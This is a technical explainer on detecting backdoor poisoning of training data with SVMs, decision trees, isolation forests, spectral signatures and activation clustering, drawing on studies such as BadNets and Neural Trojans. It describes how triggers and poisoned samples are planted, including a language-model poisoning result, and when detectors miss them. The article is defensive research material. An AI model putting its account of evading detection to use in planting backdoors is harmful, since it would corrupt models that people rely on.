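# SVMs and decision trees as detectors of poisoned and trojaned training data

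## Poisoned training data and what an anomaly detector can look for

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data. In one form, the backdoor or trojan attack, the model works normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Defenders have tried many tools for finding the altered samples, including support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees, which are older methods that need less computation than many others. How well they work depends a good deal on what the attacker's pattern looks like in the data and how much data the defender can trust.

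### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They started from a US traffic-sign dataset of 8,612 images, added copies of stop signs with a small picture superimposed (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note), and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The networks they trained on these mixtures classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the picture. On ordinary signs the average accuracy was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer testing on ordinary signs would have noticed little. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

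In that experiment the attacker was the contractor who trained the network. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) considers the same attack by a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest crowd worker, who can change some training samples and their labels but cannot interfere with the training itself. The defender holds the data and trains the network, so they can inspect the data for poisoned samples.

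The *backdoor* is the trained model's hidden behaviour of reading a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. The sticker is the *trigger*, and each stickered stop sign in the training set is a *poisoned sample*. The attacker has to insert the poisoned samples before training and then present the trigger again once the model is in use, which is why Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, class backdoors as attacks on both training and testing.

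The *poison rate* is the share of the training set that is poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also defines the rate within a single class, and the two rates can differ greatly. If 100 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, the overall rate is 0.2%. If the dataset has ten equal classes and all 100 poisoned images carry the same label, the rate within that class is 2%, which is the relevant rate for a detector that examines each class separately.

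The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target. If the target is "speed limit", for example, a speed-limit sign with the trigger sticker is excluded because "speed limit" is already its correct label.

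Anyone who looked through the poisoned "speed limit" images would see stop signs. A *clean-label attack* avoids this mismatch by adding the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Turner and colleagues found the naive version largely ineffective, with attack success above 50% for only one class even at 25% poisoning. A network can recognise a bird without using the trigger, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Clean-label attacks succeed when the ordinary content of the poisoned images is hard to classify, and they usually need more poisoned samples, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. They are also the realistic case when the attacker can't control the labels. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform,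 but antivirus signatures supply the labels.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) and *HalluProbe* (2026) agree that checks for inconsistent labels are much less effective against clean-label attacks. A detector meant to cover these attacks has to examine the samples themselves or their effects inside the model.

### A line with a margin, and a list of questions

An anomaly detector can use two measurements of every image labelled "speed limit", each on a scale from 0 to 1: how red the sign is overall and how yellow its lower edge is. US speed-limit signs are mostly white, so they score near zero on both, while stickered stop signs score high on both.

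An SVM separates the two groups with the straight line that has the widest empty strip around it, called the margin. Suppose the clean image nearest the gap has redness 0.2 and yellowness 0.1, and the poisoned image nearest the gap has 0.6 and 0.4. If all the others lie farther from the gap, the best line passes halfway between these two images, at right angles to the segment joining them. Its equation is 4 × redness + 3 × yellowness = 2.35, and the strip is 0.5 wide. A new image that scores above 2.35 counts as poisoned. Deleting any of the other images would not move the line, because it depends only on the two nearest ones, called the support vectors. With a hundred measurements, the line becomes a flat surface in a hundred dimensions, and a function called a kernel allows the boundary to curve.

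A decision tree tests one measurement at a time. Say the class holds 90 clean images and 10 poisoned ones. The tree might first test whether yellowness exceeds 0.25, which selects all 10 poisoned images and 5 clean ones that have a yellow plate mounted underneath. Among those 15, it might then test whether redness exceeds 0.4, which separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. The training algorithm finds these thresholds by trying many splits, keeping the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, and repeating this within each group.

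The tree divides the plane with horizontal and vertical cuts, while the SVM uses one slanted line. A person can easily read why the tree flagged an image, for example because the edge is yellow and the sign is red. The SVM's score is harder to explain, but it can respond to an odd combination of measurements that are each normal on their own. A tree can only approximate this with many cuts.

### Who labels the poison?

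Both examples unrealistically assume that somebody has already marked ten images as poisoned, which would solve most of the defender's problem. This is *supervised* detection, which needs labelled examples of both clean and poisoned data. Defenders rarely have them because, as Chen and colleagues point out, only the attacker knows the trigger. A defender could make poisoned examples by adding stickers to clean images, but a detector trained on yellow squares may miss an attack that uses a flower.

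*One-class* detection needs examples of only one kind. According to Liu, Ting and Zhou's *Isolation Forest*, most anomaly detectors build a profile of normal instances and flag whatever does not conform to it. With a one-class SVM, for example, the defender fits a boundary around normal data and scores a new point by how far outside the boundary it falls. The isolation forest, which the paper proposes as an alternative, does not build a profile. It consists of many trees that split the data on a random measurement at a random threshold, and a point that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high anomaly score. These are trees in a looser sense than the one above, since they don't use labels to choose the splits.

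One-class methods need examples of normal data, which can be hard to get. Ideally, these come from a *clean reference set*, a small set of samples that the defender has reason to trust. Researchers disagree about how small this set can be. Turner and colleagues got useful results from 1,024 trusted images. Chen and colleagues criticised earlier defences for assuming 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images for a dataset as simple as MNIST (handwritten digits), and wrote that an outlier-based defence loses much of its effectiveness without any clean set. A defender with no trusted data can still fit the detector to the suspect data and hope that the poison is too rare to shift the boundary.

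### Three places to put the detector

The earliest place to look for poison is the raw training set, before any training. The defender needs only the data, not a network or graphics cards, but detection depends on whether the trigger stands out in the raw measurements. Chen and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a patch of inverted pixels in one corner as the trigger. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to split the images in each class into two groups based on their raw pixels. At 10% poison, the split reached 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score (a single number that combines detection rate and precision) of 15.8%. At 33% poison, the F1 score rose to 86.4%. K-means is neither an SVM nor a tree, so this is only indirect evidence about them, but it suggests that a patch obvious to the eye can be hard to detect among several hundred pixels.

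Alternatively, the defender can train a network on the suspect data, backdoor and all, run the training samples through it again, and record the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally for each sample. The same two-way split, applied to the last hidden layer, gave Chen and colleagues an F1 score of 99.96% at 10% poison. Their explanation is that an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign receive the same label for different reasons, and the reasons leave different activations. This route demands more of the defender, who must have the data, access to the network's internals, and the computing power to train once for the inspection and usually again after removing the poison. (For Guo and colleagues this would still be a defence at the level of the training set, because the verdict is about training samples. Their "model level" covers a separate question,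 whether a finished model contains a backdoor at all.)

The last place to put a detector is at the input of the deployed model. This suits a defender who bought the model and never saw the training data, like the customer in the original stop-sign experiment. The defender needs trusted examples of ordinary inputs and a fast detector. Guo and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where a slow filter would delay the car's decisions. The detector scores each input as it arrives, and the system can reject those that contain the trigger, but the backdoor stays in the model. The first test of SVMs and decision trees against trojans, in 2017, used them at the model's input.

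### Counting hits and false alarms

A small experiment by Turner and colleagues makes the bookkeeping concrete. They trained a classifier on their 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned and mislabelled. The score was the classifier's loss, which is high when an image's label fits badly with the classifier's prediction. Among the 300 images with the highest loss they found about 20 of the poisoned ones. If those 300 count as flagged, then:

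- The *detection rate* (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of clean samples that it flags: 280 of 49,900, or about 0.56%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned: 20 of 300, or about 6.7%.

Guo and colleagues require a detector's true positive rate and true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate) to both be close to 1. Precision, the fraction of flagged images that are poisoned, should be considered as well. In this example the true negative rate is 99.4%, but fourteen of every fifteen flagged images are clean, and that share rises at lower poison rates. The ranking is still useful, because a person who inspects the top 300 images sees about twenty poisoned ones, while 300 images drawn at random would contain 0.6 on average.

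### Few, different, and alike

*Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2012) describes anomalies as "few and different". Using an anomaly detector against poisoning assumes that poisoned samples are both. According to NIST, training-data sanitization in general relies on the second assumption, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones.

A poisoning attack can succeed with very few samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A hundred documents did not work, so the attack needed a minimum number of documents, but the poison rate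 kept falling as the clean data grew. Other attacks can need much more poison. On traffic signs, Chen and colleagues failed to plant their backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class.

The rarity of poisoned examples can also hurt the defender. According to NIST, sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

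Whether poisoned data look different from clean data depends on what the detector measures. In one of their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, having checked that this corner is always dark in clean images. A threshold on that pixel would catch every poisoned image without a false alarm, provided that the defender knew which of the 784 pixels to test. This is a *simple trigger*, meaning that its values are rare or plainly unlike clean data in the features that the detector receives. A *subtle trigger* has values, or leaves traces in the model, that lie within the range of clean data. NIST cites a result that, without some additional assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. An anomaly detector therefore relies on the assumption that the attacker's changes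 will look different in the features it receives, and that assumption can be wrong.

Poisoned samples usually carry the same trigger, so they resemble one another. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, more than 99% of the poisoned activations fell into a cluster apart from the clean ones. This grouping helps a clustering method separate the poisoned samples, but it makes them harder for an outlier detector to find, because a stop sign with a trigger sticker has many close neighbours when its class contains many others like it. A one-class SVM fitted to such a mixture may well draw its boundary around both groups. An isolation forest needs more random splits to isolate a point in the middle of a cluster than one standing alone. The encyclopedia entry *Isolation forest* mentions a 2010 extension, SCiForest, that addresses clustered anomalies.

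A clean reference set removes most of this difficulty, at least for a simple trigger, because the stickered images lie far from everything in that set, however tightly they cluster. Without a reference set, a tight group of poisoned images can look much like any minority of clean images in the class, such as signs photographed at night.

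## The 2017 test of one SVM or decision tree per class

In the first test of SVMs and decision trees against trojans, the defender had a very large clean reference set of 60,000 labelled images. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) wanted to protect people who buy a finished network and can't know what else the seller trained it to do. Their decision trees flagged 99.8% of the triggered inputs, but these inputs were unusually easy to tell from ordinary ones.

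### Buying a network from a stranger

In the paper's example, the designer of an access-control system buys a face-recognition network because training a large one can take weeks. A dishonest vendor trains it to recognise the staff and also to identify a spy as one of them. Tests on photographs of staff won't expose this. The designer has no known good copy to compare the network with, and an occasional mistake is weak evidence of tampering because every neural network makes some.

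The buyer never sees the vendor's training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that defenders can inspect poisoned data only when the attack came through data collection. In other attacks, the trigger stays hidden until the attacker uses it. Liu and colleagues therefore put a filter in front of the network to hold back any input that looks abnormal.

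The buyer needs clean, correctly labelled data to build the filter. The paper assumes that the buyer knows the original training and test data, or at least the distribution they came from. This assumption is generous, because a buyer with all those labelled images would need little more than the means to train the network in-house.

### One classifier for each digit

The buyer has no trojan inputs for training a supervised detector, so Liu and colleagues used the ordinary class labels instead. For handwritten digits, the procedure is:

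1. Take the clean images and mark every 0 as positive and every other digit as negative. Train an SVM or a decision tree to separate the two groups.
2. Do the same for 1, 2 and so on, which gives ten classifiers.
3. Run each new input through all ten. If at least one of them labels it positive, pass it on to the network.
4. If all ten label it negative, reject it.

The 7 classifier should accept a handwritten 7, and the other nine should reject it. The image also passes if the 7 classifier rejects it and the 1 classifier wrongly accepts it, because acceptance by any one classifier is enough.

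Training the classifiers requires no poisoned examples, because each one uses the other digits as its negative examples. The filter doesn't need the purchased network either, so *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) classes it with the methods that examine the distribution of the data and require no knowledge of the model.

The paper argues that a legitimate image must belong to one of the ten classes, so one of the classifiers should recognise it. That is a good reason to expect few false alarms. But the filter also depends on all ten classifiers rejecting an illegitimate image, and nothing in the training ensures this. The classifier for 7s has only learned to separate 7s from other digits. Its output for a letter, a face or a 7 with a sticker depends on which side of the boundary the image happens to fall.

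Adding classes also raises the chance that at least one classifier wrongly accepts a strange image. If each classifier had an independent 1% chance of doing so, ten classifiers together would let through about 10% of such images, and a hundred would let through about 63%. The paper tested only the ten-class case.

### Handwritten digits and printed fours

The experiment used MNIST and a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), one hidden layer of 300 neurons and 10 outputs (one per digit). Liu and colleagues chose images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts as triggers. They added 864 of these to the 60,000 handwritten training digits, a poison rate of about 1.4%.

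They trained one clean network and ten backdoored networks, each with a different digit as the attacker's target label. The backdoored network whose target was 4 had learned nothing harmful, since 4 is the correct label for a printed 4. On 152 printed fours held out of training, the backdoored networks gave the target label 99.2% of the time on average. On 10,000 ordinary test digits, their average accuracy was 97.77%, against 97.97% for the clean network.

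Liu and colleagues trained the SVMs and decision trees on only the 60,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on the 10,000 clean test digits and 1,016 printed fours. Since 864 and 152 make 1,016, they probably used every printed four they had, including those used to plant the backdoors. That would not have given the detectors an unfair advantage, because they had not trained on any printed fours.

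### A thousand trojans and twelve hundred false alarms

The paper reports the detection rates and false positive rates, and the approximate counts follow from them:

| | SVMs | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 72.6% | 99.8% |
| Printed fours flagged, of 1,016 | 738 | 1,014 |
| Printed fours missed | 278 | 2 |
| False positive rate | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| Clean digits flagged, of 10,000 | 1,340 | 1,220 |
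| Precision in this test | 36% | 45% |

The decision trees missed almost no trojaned images, but they rejected about one clean digit in eight. The backdoored networks misclassified only about 223 of the same 10,000 clean digits, so the filter rejected more than five times as many clean images as the networks would have got wrong. At an office door, that false positive rate would mean refusing staff about once in every eight attempts. More than half of the images the trees flagged were clean, even though the test contained one trojaned image for every ten clean digits, and precision would be much lower where triggers are rare.

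Liu and colleagues recommended the trees for cases where a triggered trojan could do serious harm and a moderate number of false alarms is acceptable. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) probably refers to the same filter when it describes a method that is easy to implement but has a very high false alarm rate. (It credits the method to "Liu et al.", but its reference number leads to a different paper, on hardware trojans.) Guo and colleagues leave the filter out of their table of six input-level defences. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still cites Liu and colleagues' paper.

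A clean 7 causes a false alarm only if the 7 classifier misses it and no other classifier accepts it by mistake. The trees must therefore have missed at least 12.2% of the digits they were trained to recognise. More accurate classifiers might reduce the false alarms without any new idea about trojans, although classifiers that accept more handwriting could also accept more printed fours. The paper did not explore this.

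The paper also doesn't explain why the trees beat the SVMs. Part of the reason may be that only about a tenth of the training images are positive for any one classifier, so a tree tends to output "no" unless an image passes a particular series of tests. A printed 4 whose strokes are thicker or slightly shifted could easily fail one of them. An SVM with a straight boundary outputs "yes" for everything on one side, however far away, so a strange image can land there by accident. This explanation is speculative and would not hold for every kernel. The paper doesn't report the kernel, the tree settings or the input features. It also gives only one pair of rates per method, although moving the SVM's cutoff would have traded missed trojans against false alarms. These trees clearly beat these SVMs on printed fours, but it would be rash to generalise from that result.

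### Retraining and the autoencoder

The paper tested two other remedies on the same backdoors. The first was to keep training the purchased network on clean, labelled digits to try to overwrite the backdoor. Training on 12,000 images, a fifth of the original clean set, lowered the average activation rate to 5.9%, but also lowered accuracy on clean digits by about two percentage points. For this, the buyer needs correct labels and a network whose weights can still be changed.

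The other remedy was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Liu and colleagues trained one on the 60,000 clean digits and placed it between the input and the purchased network. It reproduced handwritten digits well but distorted printed fours, sometimes so badly that a person could not tell which digit they were. This disabled 90.2% of the triggers and lowered the backdoored networks' clean accuracy by 2.36 percentage points. The method requires neither labels nor access to the weights.

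The 90.2% figure understates how well the autoencoder worked. Liu and colleagues counted a trojan as triggered whenever the network gave the attacker's label, and they averaged over ten networks whose target labels covered all ten digits. A network with no backdoor would also give each printed 4 some label, which would match exactly one of the ten targets, so its average "activation rate" would be 10%. With the autoencoder in place, the rate was 9.8%, and the backdoored networks gave the same output as the clean network for 96.8% of the printed fours. The autoencoder therefore removed practically all of the backdoor's effect, and retraining's lower rate of 5.9% is not evidence that retraining works better.

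For this trigger, most buyers would be better off with the autoencoder than with the trees, because it loses two or three correct answers in a hundred, while the trees reject twelve inputs in a hundred. The trees' one practical advantage is that a rejected input warns the buyer of a possible attack, whereas the autoencoder disables the trigger without a warning.

### A small mark on a genuine digit

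Liu and colleagues argued that a trigger should come from a different distribution than the legitimate data, because otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. They took "a different distribution" to mean an entirely different image, such as a spy's face or a printed digit. But the yellow square in the stop-sign attack also escaped ordinary testing, even though nearly all of the picture was still a normal stop sign.

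*ConFoc* (Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, 2020), a later defence, covers only attacks of this second kind. It assumes that clean and triggered samples belong to the same distribution and that the trigger doesn't cover the object in the picture. The 2017 experiment contains no such trigger. A classifier trained on clean stop signs may well accept a stop sign with a sticker, and the filter passes any sample that at least one classifier accepts.

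We can work out without an experiment that the filter would not detect the single bright corner pixel from the *BadNets* digit tests. A decision tree trained on the raw pixels of clean images can't split on that pixel, because it is dark in all of them. Each of the ten trees would therefore give the same answer with or without the trigger, and the filter would reject triggered digits at the same rate as clean ones, about 12%.

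A standard SVM with a straight boundary would also miss the extra pixel, because training gives no weight to a pixel that is always zero. With a curved boundary, the SVM's output could change, because the extra pixel moves the image farther from all the training images. None of this comes from the paper, which did not test small marks.

The ten classifiers miss a trigger that a single threshold could catch because they learn only the differences between digits, and the corner pixel doesn't help tell a 3 from an 8. A one-class SVM fitted to all the clean data together has at least a chance of detecting it.

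Comparing the filter's answer with the network's might also help. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava mistakenly describe the 2017 method as doing this, though their version is arguably the better design for small marks. If the stop-sign classifier accepts a picture that the network classifies as a speed-limit sign, the disagreement is suspicious even though the picture looks normal.

Guo and colleagues describe a detector by Kwon and colleagues that trains a second network on trusted data and runs each input through both. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it caught 79% of triggered inputs but also flagged 19% of clean ones, so false alarms remain a problem here too.

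A later system called RAID uses suspicious incoming data as the SVM's negative examples, whereas the 2017 classifiers had only other digits. According to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, RAID first picks out incoming data that differ from the clean data, then trains a two-class SVM on the clean data and a purified set of these anomalies, with updates in real time.

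### From screening inputs to cleaning a training set

The 2017 filter screened inputs at the time of use, but a defender with a suspect training set wants to remove the poison before training. The trees might work for this too, because 864 of the 1,016 printed fours in the experiment were probably the poisoned training samples themselves. With the same 60,000 clean digits as a separate reference set, the trees would presumably have flagged nearly all of those samples, though a defender who has 60,000 trusted images has little need for the suspect ones.

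The classifiers would be less accurate with a smaller trusted set, and without one they would have to train on the suspect data. The 7 classifier would then learn to accept printed fours labelled "7", because they would be among its positive examples. Splitting the data in two and checking each half with classifiers trained on the other doesn't solve this, because the same trigger would normally occur in both halves.

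The rule for accepting a sample would also have to change. Every training sample has a label, so the defender can require the classifier for that label to accept the sample. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" passes the 2017 rule if the stop-sign classifier accepts it, but the stricter rule requires the speed-limit classifier to accept it, and one trained on clean signs probably won't. This amounts to a label check much like the one Turner and colleagues tried, so it does little against clean-label attacks.

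The consequences of both kinds of error change as well. At a false positive rate of 12.2%, the trees would discard about 7,300 of 60,000 clean digits, even if the set contained no poison. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, most studies of data inspection don't report false positives for sets without poison. Discarding a training image does less harm than locking out an employee, but the discarded images would probably include much of the unusual handwriting that a network needs in its training data.

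Missing a trojaned input to a deployed network lets one attack through, but poisoned examples missed in the training set may still give the network a lasting backdoor. At the SVMs' detection rate, about 237 of the 864 printed fours would remain in the training set. Liu and colleagues did not test whether so few would be enough to create the backdoor. A defender could get some idea by training a network on the filtered data and seeing whether it still gives the flagged images the attacker's label.

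## Choosing what the detector sees

An SVM or decision tree works only with the numbers the defender gives it, which can be the raw data, a short list of selected features, or the activations of a network trained on the suspect data. The choice of input can matter more than the choice of detector, because poisoned images that are undetectable in one form can be easy to detect in another.

### Distance from the average photograph

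Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried one of the simplest outlier checks. (This is not the Chen of the activation experiments on MNIST.) They had planted backdoors in face-recognition networks by adding as few as 5 poisoned photographs, or about 50 for another kind of attack, to a training set of around 600,000. To look for the poisoned photographs, they averaged the whole training set, measured how far each photograph was from that average, and removed the farthest 5%, or about 30,000 photographs. They tried this against two of their strongest attacks, and it removed none of the poisoned photographs.

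Removing 5% of the photographs at random would probably have caught more poisoned ones than removing those farthest from the average. If 57 had been poisoned, a random cut would have caught about three. That number of poisoned photographs was enough for one of the attacks to succeed more than 90% of the time. The photographs farthest from the average were probably just very dark, very bright or oddly framed.

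A small trigger is hard to detect from a sample's distance to the average because that distance combines every measurement. Suppose each clean sample has 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its squared distance from the average is the sum of the 1,000 squared measurements, which has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose a trigger then sets five measurements to 3, a value that any one measurement in a clean sample exceeds about once in 740 times. The five squares add up to 45 instead of about 5, so the total rises to about 1,040. That increase is smaller than the ordinary variation between clean samples. A cutoff that removes 5% of the clean samples would catch about 22% of the poisoned ones.

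Photographs are harder because neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together. If the 1,000 measurements fell into groups of ten that varied identically, the clean total would vary by about 141, and the extra 40 would be hard to detect.

SVMs can have this problem too, since the most common nonlinear kernel compares two samples only by the total distance between them. An isolation forest doesn't add up distances, but it picks measurements at random, so only one split in 200 would use any of the five that the trigger changed.

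### A shorter list of features

If the detector received only the five altered measurements, their sum would be about 5, give or take 3, for clean samples and 45 for poisoned ones, so almost any detector could tell them apart. In one malware experiment, selecting 32 features raised the detection rate from about 1% to 100%.

Choosing which features to keep is difficult because the defender doesn't know the trigger. One reasonable approach is to train a model on the suspect data and keep the features that most influence its predictions, because a working trigger has to influence them too. But a trigger present in 0.2% of the samples may rank low when the defender averages that influence over the whole dataset.

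Routine feature selection can also remove evidence of poisoning. A common clean-up step is to drop features that hardly vary. At a poison rate of 0.2%, the corner pixel from the *BadNets* digit tests would be dark in 99.8% of the training images, so this step would discard the only feature that reveals the attack.

Scaling has the opposite effect. Many people divide each column by its standard deviation before fitting a detector, and this pixel's standard deviation is only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. A poisoned image therefore lies 22 standard deviations from the average on that pixel. After scaling, this adds about 499 to the image's squared distance, enough to stand out among 784 pixels. At a poison rate of 10%, the pixel would add only 9. Scaling also causes false alarms because it inflates rare but harmless values, such as a pen stroke that strays to the edge of a single clean image.

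### How training strengthens the trigger

If the detector sees activations instead of raw inputs, the network's training has already done some of the selecting. For example, a poisoned training set might contain stop signs that carry a sticker and are labelled "speed limit". Nearly everything in these images is evidence against the label, and the sticker is the only thing they share that predicts it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, so it strengthens the sticker's effect until that effect outweighs the red octagon and the word STOP. A sticker that covers a few pixels of the input can then account for a large part of the activations in the later layers.

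*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives essentially this explanation. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) adds that the network may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with its main task, in which case training does not push the poisoned activations to resemble the clean ones. The two explanations are compatible. Several defences that filter training data still rely on the separation between poisoned and clean activations, according to *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), which used activation clustering to test whether it also holds in speech models.

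The first explanation is weaker for clean-label attacks, and neither applies unless the network has actually learned the backdoor.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues turned this into a procedure in 2018:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the activations of every sample at a late layer and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction along which these centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector, *v*.
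4. Give each sample the score ((activations − class average) · *v*)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects. Then retrain from scratch.

The score is squared because the direction has no natural sign, so the poison may lie at either end of it. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses this score, but without the square, and flags only samples far above the mean. A defender who omits the square should check both ends.

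The direction of greatest variation points towards the poison if the poisoned group is far enough away. In a class with a poisoned share ε, the gap between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε) × gap² to the variance along the line that joins them. This added variance has to exceed the variation within the groups. Tran and colleagues prove that a squared gap of at least 6σ²/ε is enough, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. Their proof requires a gap of about 11σ at 5% poison and more than 24σ at 1%, so rarer poison must lie farther out. They did not try to find the smallest constant, and smaller gaps may well be enough.

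*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each attack added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Over the eight attacks in the paper's main results, one round of removal removed about 95% of the poisoned images when there were 250 and 99.7% when there were 500. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

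The misses fit the explanation about training. With 250 poisoned images, removal left none in the data for the four backdoors that worked at least 97.9% of the time. It left 57 for the weakest backdoor, which worked 74.2% of the time.

The procedure discards a lot of clean data. To find 250 poisoned images in an unknown class, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean. The retrained networks still classified 92% to 93% of the ordinary test images correctly, about the same as before.

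Tran and colleagues also tried simpler scores on the same activations. When they scored images by the length of the activation vector, clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially, and projecting onto a random direction didn't separate them either. Using activations therefore doesn't solve the total-distance problem if the detector still sums over all of them. The full procedure failed on raw pixels, even after they switched off the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger.

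One NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) was still concerned after the rebuttal that nobody had tested the method against harmless outliers. The objection is fair, because the top direction is the one along which the data vary most, and in a clean class it might pick out photographs taken at night. The paper partly answers this with an experiment that put cats and dogs in a single class called "pets". When that class was the target, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, so ordinary variety within a class needn't defeat it.

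### Activation clustering

The other procedure from 2018 is the two-way split of activations by Chen and colleagues. Before k-means splits a class, the method reduces the activations to ten numbers per sample with independent component analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements by a few. The reduction is necessary because distances tell near points from far ones less well as the number of dimensions grows. (Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as ten.)

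K-means always returns two groups, even from a clean class, so the defender has to examine the smaller one. Its size is a clue that is easy to check. Clean classes split anywhere from nearly even to 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, so by size alone it looks like a clean class.

The most reliable test was to train a second network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. If the second network classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, those images are probably poisoned. This worked in every case tested, though it requires another training run.

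A person can also inspect the groups. The average picture of the poisoned "speed limit" group was recognisably a stop sign. In a set of film reviews, the most prominent word in the smaller group was "travelerthehorse". To simulate an attack, the researchers had added this signature to favourable reviews labelled as negative.

On both the traffic signs and the film reviews, the method found every poisoned sample with no false alarms. On the digits, clustering the raw pixels had a poor average F1 score, and for four of the ten classes the score was below 1%. All three datasets had conspicuous triggers in at least 10% of the class, so the method's results show how it performs under good conditions.

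Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that the poison is a minority of its class. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned groups are a distance D apart, the class average lies εD from the clean group and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned one. At 5% poison, the typical squared score of a poisoned sample is therefore 361 times that of a clean one. At 50%, the scores are equal, and beyond that the clean samples score higher.

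In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, which put 5,000 mislabelled images into a class that already had 5,000 of its own. The spectral ranking was barely better than chance, and the clustering flagged nothing, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. Tamang's version of clustering ignores the smaller group if it exceeds 35% of the class, a rule meant to prevent false alarms in clean classes.

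Both procedures produce data that would suit an SVM or a tree, though neither uses one. A defender can keep the ten numbers per sample and replace k-means with a one-class SVM or an isolation forest.

### An SVM fitted with the answers

When a detector fails on activations, the problem may be the detector or the activations. Researchers can find out which, because they planted the poison and know which samples carry it. They train a linear two-class SVM on the activations, using the true poisoned and clean labels, and measure each sample's distance from the boundary.

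In the earlier example with redness and yellowness, a sample's signed distance from the boundary is (4 × redness + 3 × yellowness − 2.35) / 5. The nearest poisoned image is at +0.25 and the nearest clean one is at −0.25. Plotting the distances for all the samples gives two humps with a gap between them. A linear detector could have caught this poison, so any miss would be due to a flaw in the detector.

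If the humps overlap heavily, no flat boundary would have worked well, so adjusting a linear detector's threshold or settings won't help. The defender needs different features or a detector with a curved or stepped boundary. When the groups overlap, the SVM's plane isn't exactly the one with the fewest errors, but it is usually close enough for this purpose. Qi and colleagues applied this measurement in 2022 and found poisoned samples that even the best plane did not clearly separate from the clean ones.

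The measurement can also overstate how well the two classes separate. With 5,000 samples and 8,192 activations for each, a plane can almost always separate the samples perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Fitting the SVM on half of the samples and measuring the distances on the other half corrects for this, as does reducing the number of dimensions first. Even then, a gap shows only that a good plane exists, and a defender without labels still has to find it.

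*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies the same idea to whole networks. It treats every weight as a measurement and looks for a plane that separates clean models from backdoored ones. Such a plane exists for most of the backdoor problems the paper considers. The plane works as a detector, but finding it requires a collection of similar networks already labelled clean or poisoned.

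### Where to start

For a table with a few dozen meaningful columns, the raw data is a sensible starting point. Checking each column for rare values and fitting a detector to the scaled columns take little computation and no neural network. The defender needs to assume very little, although a clean reference set helps. If the table has hundreds or thousands of columns, the next step is to select a smaller set of features. Ranking them requires one extra model, and the defender then has to assume that the trigger lies among the selected features.

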